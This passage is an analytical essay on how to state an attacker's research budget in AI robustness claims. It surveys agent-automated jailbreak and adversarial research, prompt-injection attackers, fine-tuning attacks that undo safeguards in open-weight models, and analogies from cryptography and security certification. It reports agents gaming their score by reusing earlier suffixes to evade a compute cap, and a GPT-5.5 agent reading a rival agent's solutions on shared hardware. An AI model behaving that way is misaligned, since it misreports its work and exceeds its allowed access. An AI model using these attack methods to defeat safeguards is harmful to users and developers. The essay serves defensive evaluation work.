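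The researchers suspect that their setup partly explains the agents' lack of originality. The agent could learn only by running a complete attack, whereas a human researcher would stop halfway, look at what was going wrong and try something small. They regard their results as a lower bound on what research agents can do, which seems reasonable, so attackers may achieve more than these figures show. The lack of originality is still not very comforting for someone judging a defense today, because Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they studied with known techniques, and these agents were good at fitting known techniques to a new target.

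### When agents game the score

In the run of 189 variants, the agent sometimes lowered its training loss without improving the algorithm. Some variants optimized the random starting point of the search. Others began with the best suffix from a previous run and so benefited from computation that the cap was supposed to exclude.

Reusing a suffix from earlier runs makes a comparison between algorithms unfair, because every method must use the same budget. A real attacker doesn't have that constraint and would reuse a suffix that works. Someone estimating an attacker's research budget should therefore keep such a result and include the resources used in the earlier runs.

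Held-out targets expose some of this gaming, because a suffix that depends on one training request tends to do worse on others. But a method that exceeds its computing cap may do well on every target, so someone also has to read the code.

The loop needs a score that a program can compute after every experiment, and token-forcing loss is unusually convenient for this. Many goals that matter to real attackers are harder to score. It may take an expert to decide whether a model's answer would help someone with a forbidden task, and an agent scored by a crude automatic judge may learn to score well without getting the model to give useful answers. *Claudini* is therefore much better evidence about attacks with a clear numerical goal than about attacks whose success is hard to score.

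### What the research cost

The 100 experiments on the filter shared a limit of 10¹⁷ operations on the target model, a third of what one attack in the final test could use. The limit for the work on random sequences was 10¹⁷ operations per experiment, or 10¹⁹ for 100 experiments. Ten attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B could use the same amount at that test's cap of 10¹⁸ each. The total for random sequences would be five times higher if the limit applied separately to each of the five training sequences.

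None of this includes the agent's own inference (the computation it used to read, think and write code), which Panfilov and colleagues did not limit. They ran all the agents on subscription accounts, so there is no bill for each experiment. They report that one GPT-5.5 run on random sequences used 260 million tokens, or 2.6 million per experiment. At an average of 19 minutes per experiment, 100 experiments would take about 32 hours.

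A rough calculation suggests that the omission is serious. By the paper's own rule of thumb, a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process a token. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5.5, but suppose it uses 100 billion parameters for each token:

2 × 10¹¹ operations × 2.6 × 10⁸ tokens ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is five times the cap on all 100 experiments combined. The true figure could be much lower, because agents reread the same text many times and providers can store the results of earlier passes. The imbalance is probably greater for the filter. A model of this size could process only 500,000 tokens with 10¹⁷ operations, about a fifth of what GPT-5.5 used in an average experiment. "A third of one attack" is correct for computation on the target, but it would be misleading as an estimate of the computation used for the whole research.

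### Breaking published defenses one at a time

The agents in *Claudini* looked for algorithms that work on many models, but a reviewer usually wants to know whether one particular defense survives. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested agents on this narrower task with 75 defenses for image classifiers. Of these, 51 are real research code, which they found by searching more than 600,000 papers. The other 24 come from a self-study course whose creators rewrote known defenses to be as simple and clear as possible.

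The agent can see a defense's code and receives 1,000 images, which it may alter within a set limit. It breaks the defense if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered images. As with token-forcing loss, a program can check the result. General-purpose coding agents could not break any of the defenses, so the researchers built one for the task. In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added results for a newer model, Claude Opus 4, and for several agents combined.

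| Attacker | Exercise versions broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The gap between the columns is large for every attacker, and results on the exercises poorly predict results on real defenses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses.

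Half of the special agent's failures on real defenses came before it had attacked anything, which matters to anyone who wants to use an agent as a tester. The agent had to get the defense running as a function that takes an image and returns probabilities, make that function differentiable, try a single-step attack, and then extend the attack to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these four stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real defenses, so 20 of its 40 failures came at the first stage.

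Old software was a particular obstacle. No model broke any of the sixteen defenses that used the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The agents kept calling functions that this version does not have. Without those sixteen, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have scored 11 out of 35, or 31%. Human researchers had similar trouble. Carlini and colleagues identified 211 suitable papers but got the code from only 46 to run, usually giving up on the others after a few hours.

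A defense that "survived an AI agent" may therefore have survived only because its code was hard to run. A reviewer should ask how far the agent got, especially whether it obtained useful gradients. In one case the agent faced a step with no usable gradient and wrote a substitute that returned the sum of the image's pixels. The gradient was no longer zero, but it gave the attack no useful direction. In other cases the gradients pointed the wrong way, and the agent never fixed them. Much the same problems misled the human evaluators of 2018.

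The attempts cost from $0.51 per defense with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 with OpenAI's o1, and the full set took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. At $0.51 per attempt and a 13% success rate, breaking a real defense cost about $4, including failed attempts. That figure excludes the time people spent getting the defenses to run and designing the agent.

Some of the defenses already had published breaks, which the models might have seen in training. The researchers did not think this had inflated the scores much, partly because the scores were so low and partly because giving an agent the paper that describes the attack did not help significantly. Both arguments get weaker as agents improve. In *Claudini*, by contrast, agents gained a great deal from earlier work, likely because they received it as working code with scores attached and because they were newer models.

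The scores in the table date from the first half of 2025. Agents have since become far better at programming, which lets them overcome messy code and outdated libraries. Current agents would probably break well over 37% of these defenses.

### Agents with little more than a user's access

Most companies keep the weights of their commercial models private, which rules out the gradient methods in *Claudini*. But an agent can still send a message, read the response and try something else. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li used three leading models as attackers and three as defenders in 21 scenarios. The attacker could see the defender's earlier responses, while the defender treated every message as new.

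When the researchers counted only the first message, attacks succeeded between 0 and 1% of the time. Over 15 rounds, between 8.3% and 19.0% succeeded. This is a large increase for a small budget, but some of it may come from repeated attempts rather than adaptation. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 14% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁵). To separate the two effects, a tester would have to compare an attacker that learns from the responses with one that makes the same number of unrelated attempts.

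The choice of attacking model mattered too. The three attackers together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone, so a tester using only one model could miss more than half of what the group found. Part of this gain may again come from the number of attempts, because three attackers make three times as many. The attacks had little in common with those in existing benchmarks, so a fixed test drawn from those benchmarks would probably not have included them.

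Jain and colleagues also found that models with similar average attack success rates can have quite different weaknesses. As defenders, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had overall attack success rates of 8.3% and 11.1%, which the researchers treat as equivalent. Yet in one scenario, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.6 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7% of the time. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 60% figure runs from 36% to 80%. An attacker who can choose the scenario will care more about the defender's worst result than its average.

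A larger budget can also mean more agents working together. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a group of agents that exchange notes while they search for prompt injections in simple tasks with tools. The strongest versions of this attacker succeeded against even the most robust models tested. The paper suggests that highly capable models are especially good at coordinating in such a group. If so, a budget of "100 agents for a day" is meaningful only if we know which model the agents run on.

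Some defenses still work against automated attackers. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten defenses against prompt injection with an attacker that adapts automatically. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, five of the defenses kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but the adaptive attacker succeeded more often against four of those five. The exception was Progent, which enforces rules about which tools an agent may use and how. Some other defenses that constrain the system around the model, instead of relying on the model or a filter to recognize malicious text, also gave some protection. This fits what Nasr and colleagues expected of designs like CaMeL. An attacking agent can reword an injection as often as its budget allows, but if the rules forbid the action the attacker wants, rewording helps only when permitted actions can achieve the same goal.

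## How cryptography, safe testing and product certification state resistance to attack

Cryptographers, safe makers and certification bodies have long had to state how much effort by an attacker a product can resist. Their claims can help someone writing a robustness claim for an AI system, but most measure the work of carrying out an attack and account for the work of inventing one only indirectly.

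### Cryptography: the cost of the best known attack

In cryptography, Kerckhoffs' principle is to assume that the attacker knows the design. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key remains secret. A key is shorter than a design and easier to replace. The principle also simplifies security claims, because nobody has to estimate how long an attacker would take to work out the design. AI developers can apply only part of this, because most of their safeguards have no key. If attackers learn how a filter works, the developer can't restore its secrecy by replacing a key.

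Cryptographers usually state the effort needed to break a system, called its work factor, in bits. A system has k bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2ᵏ operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the same idea to language models in their compute curves.

Concrete security, which Mihir Bellare, Phillip Rogaway and colleagues developed in the 1990s, also covers an attacker who stops early and hopes to be lucky. A scheme is secure in this sense if every attacker with running time at most t succeeds with probability at most e. Take AES-128, a very widely used cipher with 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and an attacker who tests a trillion keys per second for ten years:

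t = 10¹² keys per second × 3.2 × 10⁸ seconds = 3.2 × 10²⁰ keys

e = 3.2 × 10²⁰ / 3.4 × 10³⁸ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁹

That is about one chance in a billion billion. The same machine could try every key of DES, an older standard with 56-bit keys, in 20 hours.

This closely resembles the budget form of a robustness claim, with one limit on resources and another on probability. Nobody can prove such a bound for AES, since read literally it covers even algorithms that nobody has invented. The calculation shows what an attacker achieves by guessing keys, and cryptographers assume that no other method does much better. They can often prove that a larger system is secure if some simpler problem is hard, but they then use the best attack they know to estimate how hard that problem is.

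The running time t also leaves out preparation. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange showed in *Non-uniform Cracks in the Concrete* (2013) that an attacker who first used about 2¹⁷⁰ operations to build a table could then find any private key on P-256, a common elliptic curve, in about 2⁸⁵ operations instead of 2¹²⁸. A definition that counts only the final run would put the curve's security at 85 bits, although no one could do enough computation to build the table.

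### What years of failed attempts are worth

Because attackers may invent better methods, cryptographers trust a scheme only after experts have publicly tried for years to break it, and they add a safety margin.

AES-128 shows how a security margin works. The cipher scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers measure their progress by how many rounds they can attack. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to find an improved attack on a seven-round version. The attack runs 200 to 800 times faster than the method it builds on, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). The seven-round version therefore loses eight to ten bits of security, but the other three rounds still protect the full cipher.

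A margin of this kind protects against gradual progress, but it failed for two schemes that had reached the late stages of NIST's selection of cryptography to resist quantum computers. Rainbow, a signature scheme, dated from 2005. In February 2022 Ward Beullens recovered a key at its lowest security level in 53 hours on average (*Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*). SIKE, a method for exchanging keys, grew out of a 2011 proposal. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its lowest level in about an hour on one processor core. NIST meant that level to be as hard to break as AES-128, but an hour on one core is only about 2⁴³ clock cycles. The estimated work factor had dropped by some 85 bits with no change to the scheme.

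Larger keys could have offset the attack on Rainbow, though they would have made the scheme slower and increased its size. They could not have protected SIKE, because the computation needed for that attack grows too slowly with key size. Castryck and Decru based the SIKE attack on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, so someone could have found it at any time since SIKE was introduced. Eleven years of failed attempts showed only that the people trying had not connected the theorem with the problem.

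### When AI does the research

The Exponential Time Hypothesis had a longer record. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each on three variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some constant c above zero. Many other results about how hard problems are to solve depended on the conjecture.

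In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the hypothesis. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows like n log log n / √(log n), which is eventually smaller than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a rare figure for research cost. Its model found the core algorithm with no human input, using 14 million output tokens, which would cost $700 at an assumed price of $50 per million. This excludes the cost of training the model, and outsiders can't tell how many other runs failed.

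About two years earlier, Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch had drafted a note on why theorists believed this hypothesis and two others. The other two limit how fast any method can find three numbers that add up to zero (3SUM) or compute all the shortest paths in a network (APSP). For each hypothesis, Gasarch's first reason was that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, which he called worth noting, though not mathematical evidence. By the time the note appeared, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), AI had refuted all three. A fourth conjecture that Gasarch favored, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true.

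These refutations have had little effect on practical computing so far. For 3SUM, the exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992, which would save less than 2% of the work on a billion numbers even without overheads. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm tries every possibility on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. So a belief about what attackers could ever achieve was wrong, but solving any real instance takes as much work as before. Others quickly built on the first result, with two researchers posting simpler proofs within days and Cook (2026) reporting a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* a month after the announcements.

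Cryptographers face the same gap between theory and practice with lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of NIST's new standards. In November 2026, Anthropic shared a quantum attack on structured lattices, those with extra algebraic regularity. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a review group of cryptographers, concludes that the attack requires vastly more resources than older ones at the sizes in use, but the group expects improvements soon. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes with different foundations and make each scheme easy to replace. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and the group treats this as meaningful evidence that mainstream systems built on them are secure. Failed automated research can therefore support a security claim, as failed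 human research did.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They are withholding their methods and the exact timing, so outsiders cannot estimate the research budget.

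A underlying problem's long record of resisting attack also does not carry over to every scheme built on it. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026), agents proposed and tested attacks on published schemes before a human reviewed the results. Eight constructions failed at their stated parameters or claims, and three further targets yielded no attack. In one case the flaw was in a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, which the sender could open to show any message. The failures were in how the designers had used their assumptions, not in the assumptions themselves. AI safeguards are in an even weaker position, since most are only a few years old and few experts have studied any one of them.

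A simple model shows why automation changes the value of a clean record. Suppose that each expert-year of research has the same unknown chance of producing a break, and that we start with no view of how large that chance is. After N expert-years without a break, the probability that the scheme survives another M is

P = N / (N + M)

If a scheme has survived 500 expert-years of attempts to break it and faces 20 more each year, the model gives it a 96% chance of surviving the next year. If agents do the equivalent of 2,000 expert-years of work in that time, the chance falls to 20%, although the scheme's record is the same. The numbers are invented, and the model treats human and machine research as interchangeable, which they are not. It also ignores any structural reason to expect a scheme to hold. Still, the example suggests that authors should report past failures to break a system as an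 amount of work and describe who or what did it, because "unbroken for ten years" tells a reader little about how the system would hold up against an attacker who can do ten years' work in a week.

### Safes: minutes and permitted tools

Safe ratings specify the tools and time an attacker is allowed. Underwriters Laboratories, a US testing company, rates a safe TL-15 if its testers cannot open the door, or cut a six-square-inch hole through it, in 15 minutes with hand tools, drills and other portable power tools. TL-30 allows 30 minutes and adds cutting wheels and power saws. TRTL-30 adds torches, and TXTL-60 allows an hour and adds explosives. The limits are in net working time, so the clock stops when the testers rest or discuss what to do next.

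Few AI tests describe the attacker's tools so exactly. "Thirty hours of red-teaming" could mean typing prompts by hand or using a coding agent and a library of 33 attacks, and the results in *Claudini* suggest that these are very different budgets.

Net working time is a poor model for AI attacks, though, because it excludes the time testers spend studying the manufacturer's drawings and planning their approach. That exclusion makes sense for burglary, because a burglar has to spend the working time at every safe and may get caught while doing so. With a universal jailbreak, nearly all the effort goes into the planning.

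### Common Criteria: a score for the whole attack

Common Criteria is an international system for certifying security products such as smart cards and firewalls. Evaluators look for ways to attack a product and score each attack on five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity (how much access to the product the attack needs) and equipment. The total is the attack potential, a measure of how capable an attacker has to be. Under version 3.1 of the evaluation method, an attack that scores up to 9 needs only a basic attacker. The next bands are enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19) and high (20 to 24).

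Suppose an expert needs three weeks and some restricted documents to find an injection that works on the email assistant described earlier. The table shows the scores for this attack and for the same attack when a less skilled person's AI agent finds it in an afternoon.

| Factor | Expert working by hand | Proficient person with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a day: 0 |
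| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 14 (moderate) | 7 (basic) |

If the evaluators find no easier attack, the assistant in the first column resists enhanced-basic attackers. The same assistant earns no rating in the second column.

Unlike a safe's rating, this score includes research, because elapsed time covers identifying a weakness and developing the attack as well as carrying it out. The guidance for smart cards separately scores the effort of identification (creating an attack and showing that it works) and exploitation (repeating it on another card). This is very close to the distinction between research and execution budgets.

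The score has weaknesses. The points come from expert judgment, and adding them assumes that time and skill can substitute for each other. Evaluators also have to decide whether an AI agent counts as expertise or equipment. Giving points for restricted knowledge rewards secrecy, which Kerckhoffs advised designers not to rely on. The score also covers only the attacks that evaluators thought of.

### The market price of a break

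Stuart Schechter's *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002) proposes measuring a system's quality through a market in which a firm pays testers for reports of new defects. The measure is the price at which someone is willing to find, demonstrate and report one. If a firm keeps raising its reward until someone claims it, the unclaimed offers give a rough lower limit on that price.

A price of this kind includes the cost of research and the risk of failure. A tester who expects to spend $20,000 on a search with a one-in-ten chance of success needs a reward of at least $200,000 to break even. If agents cut the cost of the search to $2,000, a reward of $20,000 is enough. The price would fall without anyone revising a scoring table, provided that people with such agents take part.

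An unclaimed reward is limited evidence of security, because it reflects only what the participants know and think worth trying. In 2021 Microsoft offered $50,000 for breaking a small version of SIKE. Nobody collected until the following year, when Castryck and Decru's method broke it in minutes. Criminals or governments may also pay more for a flaw than the firm does, and some people who could find one will not sell it to anyone. These limits also apply to bounties for AI jailbreaks.

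### What each form counts and omits

Of these forms, only attack potential and market price include the cost of inventing an attack. Attack potential relies on evaluators' judgment to estimate that cost, and a market price depends on who takes part in the market. The other forms are more precise because they measure something narrower.

| Form of claim | Counts | Omits | Useful for an AI robustness claim |
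|---|---|---|---|
| Work factor, in bits | Computation to run the best known attack | The cost of finding a better attack | A common unit for execution cost |
| Concrete security | Running time and probability of success | Preparation, and any proof that covers unknown attacks on real ciphers | Stating a budget and a probability together |
| Safe rating | Net working time with listed tools | Study and planning | An exact list of what the attacker may use |
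| Attack potential | Time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment, including research | Attacks the evaluators did not think of | Separate scores for finding an attack and repeating it |
| Market price | Everything a seller wants payment for, including the risk of failure | People who do not take part or who sell elsewhere | A figure that can follow changes in the cost of research |

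## Writing down the attacker's budget

A claim in the budget form is only as clear as its description of B, the attacker's research budget. The ten entries below give enough detail for another team to repeat the test and for readers to judge whether the attackers they worry about could do more.

### The entries

*Expert hours* should include reading and planning, which the net working time in a safe rating excludes. The author should also state how many people worked, what experience they had, and whether the hours are a total or per person.

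The author should give exact versions of the *agent model and its tools*. In *Claudini*, the best algorithms by Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached losses of 0.24 and 0.26 on held-out sequences. GPT-5.5 reached 2.10, after the researchers ruled out a shortcut, and GLM-5.1 reached 3.64. Automatic tuning of a published method reached 2.45 without an agent, so a tester who had picked GLM-5.1 would have done better with automatic tuning. The author should also list what the agent could access. In one run, the GPT-5.5 agent found that a Claude agent was working on the same processors, read its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

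*Agent tokens or dollars* should cover every run, including failed ones. *Compute for experiments* is the processing the attacks themselves use during development. It needs its own line because it may be much larger or smaller than the amount spent on the agent.

*Queries to the target* matter most when the attacker can't download the model. The author has to decide whether testers face the same rate limits and account bans as ordinary users. Only queries used to find a method count here.

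*Elapsed time* differs from hours worked, because a hundred agents can do a hundred days' work in one day. Elapsed time also matters when the defense changes during the search. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that uses newly discovered jailbreaks to update the model and its filters every 24 hours, so a three-week search would span about twenty versions.

The *access level* entry should state whether testers could use stand-in models. "Black-box" is not specific enough, because an attacker who can only query the target may still do white-box research on a similar model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized GCG strings on one open model and tried them on another, Qwen3-8B, where the strings worked on 15% of requests.

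*Knowledge of the defense* should be complete by default, following Kerckhoffs' principle. This could mean a two-page description or the full source code, but an agent can run experiments only if it has the code.

The *library of earlier methods* is the set of attacks the tester starts with. It should be a named public collection where possible, because the library mattered so much in *Claudini*. Finally, the *date* lets readers work out which agents were for sale, what they cost and which attacks people had already published.

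### Operations, dollars and hours

Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to measure attacks in arithmetic operations. The count doesn't depend on which processor runs the attack, and it puts gradient steps, attacking models and judging models on one scale. Readers can convert the count to energy, processor-hours or dollars with a factor that depends on the hardware or the contract.

The conversion from operations to dollars varies widely, however. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an H100, a data-center processor, costs $4 an hour and runs at 34% of its peak speed, or about $3.30 per 10¹⁸ operations. At this rate, the 400 trillion operations that GCG needed per request on Qwen2.5-7B cost about a tenth of a cent. But the GCG runs by Ehghaghi and colleagues took up to 10 hours on a smaller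 processor for 200 requests, or up to 3 minutes each. At an assumed $1 an hour, that is up to 5 cents per request, nearly forty times as much. Part of the gap arises because the runs continued after half the requests had succeeded. On either figure, GCG's seventeenfold disadvantage against ready-made templates amounts to at most a few cents per request, too little to deter an attacker.

A count of operations on the target also leaves out the thinking that people or agents do. In the GPT-5.5 run described earlier, the agent's tokens would have cost $260 at an assumed average price of $1 per million, while the capped experiments would have cost $33 to $165 at the H100 rate.

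A budget in dollars can combine people, agents and processors in one total, but attackers pay different prices. Two hundred hours of expert work cost $30,000 at $150 an hour, while a hobbyist may do the same work for free. Subscriptions, free credits and stolen accounts also let attackers run agents for less than the list price. A budget in hours is easy to understand, but it counts an hour of work by a novice with a chatbot the same as an hour by an expert with fifty agents.

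An author should record the attacker's hours, tokens and processor-hours, then convert them to dollars at prices from a stated date. Readers can then redo the calculation with their own prices.

The author can also fix a target score and report the smallest expenditure that reaches it, an approach that METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, describes in a note on measuring model ability. For attacks, the figure could be the cost of a method that works on more than 1% of mailboxes. METR points out that the figure is finite only if the agent can reach the score at all. If every tester fails, the author knows only that the amounts they spent were not enough.

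### How research cost spreads

Suppose that finding a method costs R, including failed searches, and that each use costs x. If attackers use the method n times, the cost per use is

R/n + x

Anyone who obtains a published method pays only x.

In an invented example, a chatbot has a safeguard against writing fraudulent messages. Finding a universal jailbreak costs $60,000, each use costs $10 in accounts and tokens, and a fraudster expects to gain $1,500 from each use.

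| Uses of the method | Cost per use | Gain or loss per use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,010 | −$58,510 |
| 10 | $6,010 | −$4,510 |
| 41 | $1,473 | +$27 |
| 100 | $610 | +$890 |
| Any number, after publication | $10 | +$1,490 |

The safeguard looks very strong against a single fraudster who needs one message, but a hundred fraudsters who share the cost pay $610 each and make a profit. A claim that the safeguard holds against anyone with less than $30,000 would be true of each fraudster acting alone, but together they can still get past it.

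A developer who runs the model on its own servers can keep n low by detecting and blocking a jailbreak early. If it does so after ten uses, the group using the jailbreak loses money. The hypothetical developer in the paper by Clymer and colleagues also rewards people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might spend. Its red team searches the same markets and social media for jailbreaks, as real users would.

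The savings depend on what attackers share. A finished jailbreak text cuts the cost to x, which may be almost nothing. An algorithm such as those released with *Claudini* still requires a new search for each request, although a search at the filter test's cap costs only about $1 at the H100 rate. Sharing a library of methods lowers R for whoever searches next. Some sharing is accidental. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a test of hacking agents, one AI model saved time and money by using progress a different model had left on the target system.

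A budget statement should therefore specify whether it covers a lone attacker or a group that pools its money, and whether it covers attackers who wait for others to publish.

### Matching the budget to an attacker

The developer should choose the size of B based on the attackers it has in mind. Clymer and colleagues consider novices who attempt to cause large-scale harm. RAND, a US research organization, sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which appear in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026).

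| Attacker | People and time | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Novice (Clymer and colleagues) | One person with little or no relevant experience, over two weeks | Under $30,000 |
| OC1: amateur | One person with limited professional experience, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2: professional opportunist | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3: criminal syndicate | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
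| OC4: leading state-backed group | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5: top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

OC3 also includes insiders, who have less money and expertise than a syndicate but much better access. RAND created the categories in 2024 to describe the theft of AI model weights, and the 2026 report applies them to the theft of research secrets. Using them for jailbreaks or prompt injection extends them beyond theft, and a state may spend far less time and money on a jailbreak than these limits allow.

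The novice doesn't fit neatly into RAND's scale, because the novice has more money than an OC2 attacker but less skill than an OC1 attacker. This matters more now that money can buy agents, which supply some of the missing skill. An OC1 attacker with $1,000 could have paid for the $700 run that produced Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm, if the model had been on sale. A developer who relies on novices lacking expertise should check what a novice could do by spending the full $30,000 on agents.

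Clymer and colleagues ask for a red team that has at least the resources of the attackers it represents and is more skilled on average. The same rule can apply to each entry in the budget. If testers spend more hours than the attacker but use a weaker agent, it is unclear whether their test covers that attacker.

### Retraining budgets for open-weight models

Anyone who downloads a model can try to undo its safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). Researchers usually state how much fine-tuning the safeguards can withstand, in training steps (single updates of the weights) and tokens of training text.

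O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text on dual-use biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to train the material back in. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training. Safeguards added after the main training had typically failed within several hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues stopped their attacks at 10,000 steps, after two passes through their data, so their experiment does not show how many steps full recovery would take. The attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. Maiwald and colleagues assume that this time covered all four attack runs and estimate a cost of roughly $50 per run for an attacker who already has suitable data. If each run took 17 hours, the cost per run would be $170. Maiwald and colleagues also treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost ability,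 but in the original experiment the models largely withstood the attack they price at $50.

The figure also covers only one kind of attack. When O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with passages that contained the answers, none of their defenses worked.

Outside tests have generally found less resistance than designers reported. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, cite a review in which papers proposing defenses often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while other teams found resistance to several hundred. They tested 21 open models, five of them with added defenses, against nine kinds of tampering, and ran 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack to find good settings. For every model, at least one attack made it answer harmful requests while keeping most of its general ability. The result shows that a step count from a single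 choice of settings reflects very little research by the attacker. It doesn't show that harmful knowledge is equally easy to restore to models that lack it, because these safeguards teach a model to refuse.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retrained the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Before training, they rescaled some of the weights without changing the model's outputs, which took one pass over those weights and no data. After 293 updates, the rescaled filtered model answered 69.3% of its training questions correctly, against 58.5% without rescaling and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. Rescaling the unfiltered model in another way made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. On questions outside the training set, the rescaled filtered model still trailed the unfiltered model, 54% against 60%,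 and the experiment was much shorter than the original. But the number of training steps an attacker needs clearly depends on how they prepare the model, so a retraining budget has to describe the preparation too.

A more useful measure fixes the attacker's goal and counts the tokens needed to reach it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered it out of the training data, then periodically trained the model to get worse at some of the removed text. They compared this model with one that was only filtered, counting how many tokens of medical papers each had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, with the attacker's best settings for each. At about one billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, and the model with their method needed 2.09 million.

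That is a twentyfold improvement, but training costs roughly six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 1.03 × 10⁹ parameters × 2.09 × 10⁶ tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations

At the H100 rate, this costs about 4 cents, excluding the search for the best settings. A claim of "20 times more resistant" should therefore be reported with the absolute cost. The method may still be valuable, since its advantage over filtering grew with model size.

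Ratios also vary between studies. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that removing individual medical tokens, rather than whole documents, multiplied the retraining needed by almost nine for a model with 1.8 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi measured a ratio of about two for a model a little over half that size, with different filtering rates.

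Maiwald and colleagues measured full recovery in protein sequence models. They filtered out viral proteins, then retrained the models on the removed families. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, regained its lost performance for $47 to $79 of H100 time, and a model with 650 million parameters needed about $15. Both costs are within every budget in the table of attackers.

Once one person has restored a model by retraining it and posted the new weights, everyone else only has to download them, and the developer can't patch the copies. For open weights, the budget that matters most is therefore that of the best-equipped person who is willing to share the result.

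### Why a budget ages

A fixed dollar budget buys more research every year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 per year for leading models, on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also describes a rapid fall in the cost of a given capability. If attack research follows the same trend, work that takes $30,000 of agent time today will cost less than $15,000 in six months and $3,000 to $6,000 in a year.

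Attack research may not follow the trend exactly, and the price of human expertise doesn't fall this way. A smooth price curve can also be too reassuring, because it describes only what some model could already do. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Sperisen and colleagues describe a trial in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants almost never solved the harder ones, even with eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025. In 2026 the researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking.

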